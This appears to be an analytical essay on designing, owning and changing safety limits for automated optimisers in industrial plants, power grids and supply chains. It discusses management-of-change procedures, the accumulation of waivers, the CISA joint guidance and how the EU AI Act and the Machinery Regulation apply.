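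Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both tightly coupled and so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody expects. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept his description but think his conclusion is too pessimistic, because designers can loosen the coupling. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors with limited, controlled handovers and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. This separation is deliberate slack, which an optimiser scored only on flights per hour would have a reason to reduce.

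### Limits that cause failures

Even without limits and escalation, other things stop local errors, though often late. A buyer may run out of money, a supplier may question a strange order, and Knight's staff did eventually stop the router. These examples qualify premise 5, that nothing would stop such an error early.

Limits can also cause failures. Perrow argued that precautions may create new kinds of accident by adding complexity. Tests of a new safety system, for instance, helped cause the Chernobyl disaster. Dulac and colleagues describe the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 the piece broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

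A limit that many sites share can also synchronise them, as the dip counters did. Moving the limit may only shift the problem to other hours. Hein and colleagues simulated a grid fee that made electricity cheaper to deliver between midnight and 6 a.m., to draw demand away from busy hours. With the fee, the weekly peak fell within those six hours in 99 of 104 weeks, compared with 53 without it, and was still at least 90 percent as high. These simulations also used fixed prices, so they may overstate the new peak.

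These failures support designing limits better and, where possible, removing hazards instead of adding more safeguards. Dai and colleagues propose tying each safeguard to a measurable signal, a response chosen in advance and a named person who handles escalation. Knight's $2 million limit had a signal but no automatic response. In Dai and colleagues' supply-chain example, the company monitors the ratio of swings in its orders to swings in customer demand, which would detect the bullwhip effect. If the ratio passes a threshold, a simple ordering rule takes over, and if the problem persists, a person has to authorise further action.

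### The version of the claim that survives

Autonomy without limits doesn't make every system more fragile. An optimiser that controls one building's cooling can waste energy or make people uncomfortable, but it has few ways to spread a failure. An optimiser with no separate limits may also make a system safer if its objective already rewards keeping reserves, or if it responds to faults that people would miss.

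Automatic control makes a tightly coupled system more fragile when it can cause serious damage before anything independent can stop it, or when a single cause can make many controllers act together. Limits reduce this fragility if they take effect in time and don't all respond to one signal in the same way.

The evidence for the narrower claim comes mostly from conventional automation. Knight's router ran fixed code, and the protection settings in Spain and Virginia were ordinary engineering. Optimisers share the features that caused trouble in these cases, so they should carry the same risk, but the evidence about them comes mainly from simulations. Hirth's results of 260 and 5 percent show how much one assumption can change a simulation's outcome.

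Nobody has compared similar grids or supply chains with and without such limits, so the size of the effect is unknown. An electricity company could run a smaller experiment by capping the combined charging load on some neighbourhood transformers, letting charging on others respond only to price, and comparing the peak loads over a winter.

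## Who sets the limits, changes them and answers for them

Each limit needs a named owner, a recorded reason, a test and a procedure for changing it. The owner decides whether the limit changes and answers for it if it is wrong. For example, an electricity company that caps car charging on a neighbourhood transformer also has to decide who may raise the cap when customers complain. The owner shouldn't be the manager whose results depend on the optimiser's savings.

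A rule might require a chiller to stay off for two hours before it restarts, because frequent starts overheat the motor. If that reason is recorded and the company later buys a chiller that can restart after 30 minutes, an engineer can see that the rule can change. Without the recorded reason, the engineer has to guess, and may keep a useless limit or delete a necessary one. Staff can test the rule by requesting a restart after 90 minutes and confirming that the control system blocks it.

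### Changing a limit

Process plants call the procedure management of change. A US workplace-safety rule from 1992 requires plants with large quantities of hazardous chemicals to have a written version of it. For the 5 m water tank described earlier, with an operating limit of 4.5 m and a float switch at 4.8 m, it might go as follows:

1. The production manager proposes raising the operating limit to 4.6 m, and states the reason and the expected saving.
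2. An engineer from outside production reviews the hazards. If the pump fails with the inlet fully open, the water now takes 30 seconds to rise from the limit to the switch, instead of 45. The switch still prevents an overflow, but it will probably stop production more often.
3. Staff try a limit of 4.55 m for two weeks. They agree beforehand to end the trial if the float switch acts.
4. The owner of the limit approves or rejects the change after seeing the results.
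5. The control system logs the old and new values, the reason, the date and the name of the person who approved the change.
6. Staff rehearse the reversal. If the water is at 4.58 m when they restore the old limit, the inlet has to close, and the pump needs about 50 seconds to bring the level back to 4.5 m.

Any operator should be able to tighten a limit immediately, but loosening one should require the full procedure. A retrained model should also go through the procedure, even if every limit stays the same, because it may use parts of the operating envelope that the old model never used.

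### How small waivers add up

A waiver is permission to exceed a limit temporarily. Suppose a reactor has a limit of 180°C and an interlock at 200°C, and heats by 1°C a minute if cooling fails. If cooling fails at the limit, an operator has twenty minutes before the reactor reaches the interlock temperature, and needs ten of them to restore the cooling.

During a busy week, a supervisor allows 182°C. Nothing goes wrong, so the waiver stays in place, and next month another supervisor allows 184°C. Each request raises the limit by only about 1 percent. After the sixth, the limit is 192°C and the operator has eight minutes to respond, which is too few. Each supervisor compared the request with the current limit instead of the original one, so the operator lost the chance to respond without anyone deciding to give it up. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process at NASA before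 the 1986 Challenger disaster and called it the normalisation of deviance.

An optimiser makes this worse. Human operators given a limit of 182°C may still run the reactor at 175°C out of caution, but if higher temperatures are more profitable, an optimiser will stay as close to the limit as its safety margin allows. Each waiver therefore changes the plant's day-to-day operation.

Waivers should expire automatically, and reviewers should compare each waiver request with the original hazard review. The company can also require a full review if the same limit is waived twice within a year.

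### Evidence for widening an envelope on purpose

A company that wants to widen an envelope should first show that the optimiser behaves well near its present limits, because good results from the middle of the envelope are weak evidence of how it will behave at the edge. The company should also check that the fallback can take over from the new states this would allow, and recalculate the warning and trip levels. In advisory mode, the optimiser can propose actions beyond the envelope for engineers to examine before any reach the plant. ENEOS used similar stages before it moved to closed-loop control.

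Trials alone rarely provide enough evidence to justify widening a limit. To be 95 percent confident that a wider limit causes fewer than one trip in 100 days, the company needs about 300 days without a trip. Few managers will wait that long, so the decision should rest mainly on independent safeguards that still work if the optimiser fails at the new limit. A company with many sites should also widen the limit at one site first, so that a mistake doesn't affect all of them at once.

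### The joint guidance of December 2025

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published the most detailed official advice on AI in industrial control. They tell owners to record a known good state, meaning a working configuration that staff can restore from a backup. This differs from a safe state. They also advise setting thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements.

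The agencies are most cautious about AI that rewrites control logic, because problems can grow before operators notice them. They recommend intervention points, where a person steps in because of a safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the plant's state. If the AI only makes recommendations, these can go through the plant's existing management-of-change process. Logs should identify the AI separately from human users and other machines, so that investigators can tell who or what changed a setting. The agencies also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

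The guidance is voluntary and gives no numerical values for these thresholds. Its only figures come from an invented example about generator maintenance, with goals such as 25 percent less downtime. The lack of values is understandable, since a safe temperature for a server room is irrelevant to a waterworks, but two companies could follow the guidance and set very different limits. The guidance also advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, but it doesn't explain how this would work for an optimiser that acts every five minutes.

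### What EU law requires

The main duties in the EU AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the firm that develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, document its design and build in automatic logging. Under Article 14, the provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it. Those overseers must be able to understand its limitations, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The deployer, the firm that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

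Article 14 doesn't set a response time or a share of errors that people must catch. A company could install every required control and still have a reviewer who approves everything without reading it.

An industrial AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two main ways. It can be a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It can also be a safety component of certain products, such as lifts, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess them.

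In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The table shows how four systems would probably be classified, though a regulator could disagree in a particular case.

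| System | Probable position |
|---|---|
| AI that disconnects an overloaded power line to protect people and equipment | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |
| AI that stops a press when a worker's hand is near | Machinery rules, with AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| Optimiser that reduces an office building's cooling bill | Not high-risk |
| Optimiser that places purchase orders | Not high-risk |

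Many factory and supply-chain optimisers fall outside the high-risk rules because their purpose is to save money and their failure wouldn't endanger anyone. Manufacturing and retail are also not on the Act's list of infrastructure.

A program that decides how much each power station produces is harder to classify. The Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but aren't needed for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. A grid needs its dispatch program to function, so the program doesn't seem to fit that description. But a fault in the program could contribute to a blackout, which would endanger people. A utility might argue that independent safeguards would catch the fault, but the new definition doesn't say whether to take such safeguards into account when judging a component.

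The duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products. The 2026 regulation postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* confirms that critical infrastructure is one of the listed uses.

Systems in use before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model, so a private utility that installs a system in November 2027 could keep buying that model for years without meeting the new requirements. This gives companies a reason not to change an old design, even when an update would make it safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

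### Machinery

Fewer AI Act duties now apply to machinery, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The European Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the EU Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* says the level of health and safety should remain equivalent, but nobody can check this until the Commission has written the requirements.

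The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, deals with changes to limits more directly than the AI Act does. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the operators nor the machine, even while it is learning, may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard. A machine whose behaviour evolves must also stay within its defined task and movement space. An engineer could apply the same rules to an optimiser that the regulation doesn't cover.

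### Control rooms and technical standards

In North America, NERC's reliability standards require certified operators in the control rooms that run the main grid, whatever advisory software they use. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing by a working group of control-system suppliers that ISA convened, proposes a stricter rule for AI. It draws a "bright line" against generative AI acting alone in systems where a failure could have severe consequences, and would require a person, called the command broker, to make the final decision. On the grid, the proposal would restrict AI that affects the balance of supply and demand or the work of reliability coordinators.

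The participants included a NERC representative, NERC's former chief security officer, and staff from ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric. The briefing isn't an official ISA position and doesn't bind NERC.

The working group's main reason is that generative AI can respond differently to the same input, whereas other machine learning can be deterministic. Determinism makes tests easier to repeat, but it doesn't make a program safe, because a deterministic optimiser with a faulty model will make the same mistake every time, on every site that uses it. A better solution is the one the briefing describes for older digital controls, which engineers surrounded with a simple logic device that they could test completely. Like the Simplex architecture, this would work for either kind of AI.

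Technical standards don't yet fill the gap. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, organises a company's work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). It is voluntary and sets no limits for a plant. The 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TR 5469, contains no requirements that a company could certify a product against, though the standards bodies intend a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to go further. CISA and its partners observe that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT. The three documents they recommend, from the European standards body ETSI, concern cybersecurity and don't specify how reliable a learned controller has to be.

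### When several firms control one plant

Suppose a factory buys an optimiser from a software vendor and a control system from an equipment supplier. The vendor assumes the control system will reject dangerous setpoints. The supplier ships the control system with its range check switched off, because each customer has different limits. The factory assumes the vendor has tested the whole arrangement. The plant therefore has no check on dangerous setpoints, even though all three firms may have fulfilled their contracts.

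To prevent this, the contracts should name one firm for each limit and one for each test. The operator should answer for the whole set, because only the operator sees the entire plant and can shut it down. But it can't reasonably answer for a model that the vendor changes without asking. CISA and its partners recommend that operators control when AI features are on or off. Vendors should also disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. An operator should also insist on the right to refuse an update and to keep running the previous version while its engineers review the new one.

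Regulation doesn't always cover the firm that made the mistake. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* notes that US sector rules typically bind owners and operators, not equipment suppliers, and that only some sectors have a regulator. The AI Act does put duties on providers, and a firm can become a provider by changing a system's purpose. For example, a utility that disconnects overloaded lines with a program sold for forecasting demand takes over the provider's duties.

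Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider then has to supply technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if the provider clearly stated that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, so vendors of general-purpose software have a reason to say this in every contract. For systems that are high-risk from the start, the European Union requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access each supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are mostly exempt.

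These rules matter less to a factory whose optimiser isn't high-risk. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation from its maker. The liability rules don't cover a company's lost production or damage to property used only for business. If a faulty update stops production, the factory's contract with the vendor will largely determine who pays.

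### Rules that age

Fixed limits can become outdated quickly. Demand patterns change, equipment wears out, and a rule against "generative AI" may no longer suit products that combine a language model with a conventional solver. Critics of fixed rules could also cite the AI Act, whose high-risk duties the EU rewrote before they took effect. CISA and its partners expect that, as operators gain experience, some software thresholds will move from fixed values to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns.

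After an accident, an investigator has to be able to establish which limit applied at the time and whether the plant exceeded it. This is easy with a fixed limit of 180°C. If a learned program decides what counts as abnormal and engineers retrain it every week, the investigator needs the exact version and its inputs, and may still be unable to tell whether its threshold was reasonable.

A limit can vary and still be easy to audit if it follows a fixed formula. For example, a power line can carry more power on a cold, windy day than on a hot, still one. Suppose the operator replaces a fixed limit of 500 MW with a formula based on temperature and wind that keeps the limit between 450 and 600 MW. The limit may change every hour, but the formula and the two bounds change only through the management-of-change process. Anyone with the weather records can recalculate the limit for any hour. Anomaly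 detection can add warnings within these bounds, as long as it can't raise the limit.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance and the original assessment covered, because they don't count as a substantial modification. An engineer could use the same approach for a learned optimiser, approving a range within which it may adapt and setting a date to review that range. If nobody does so by then, the range should shrink back to its previous size.
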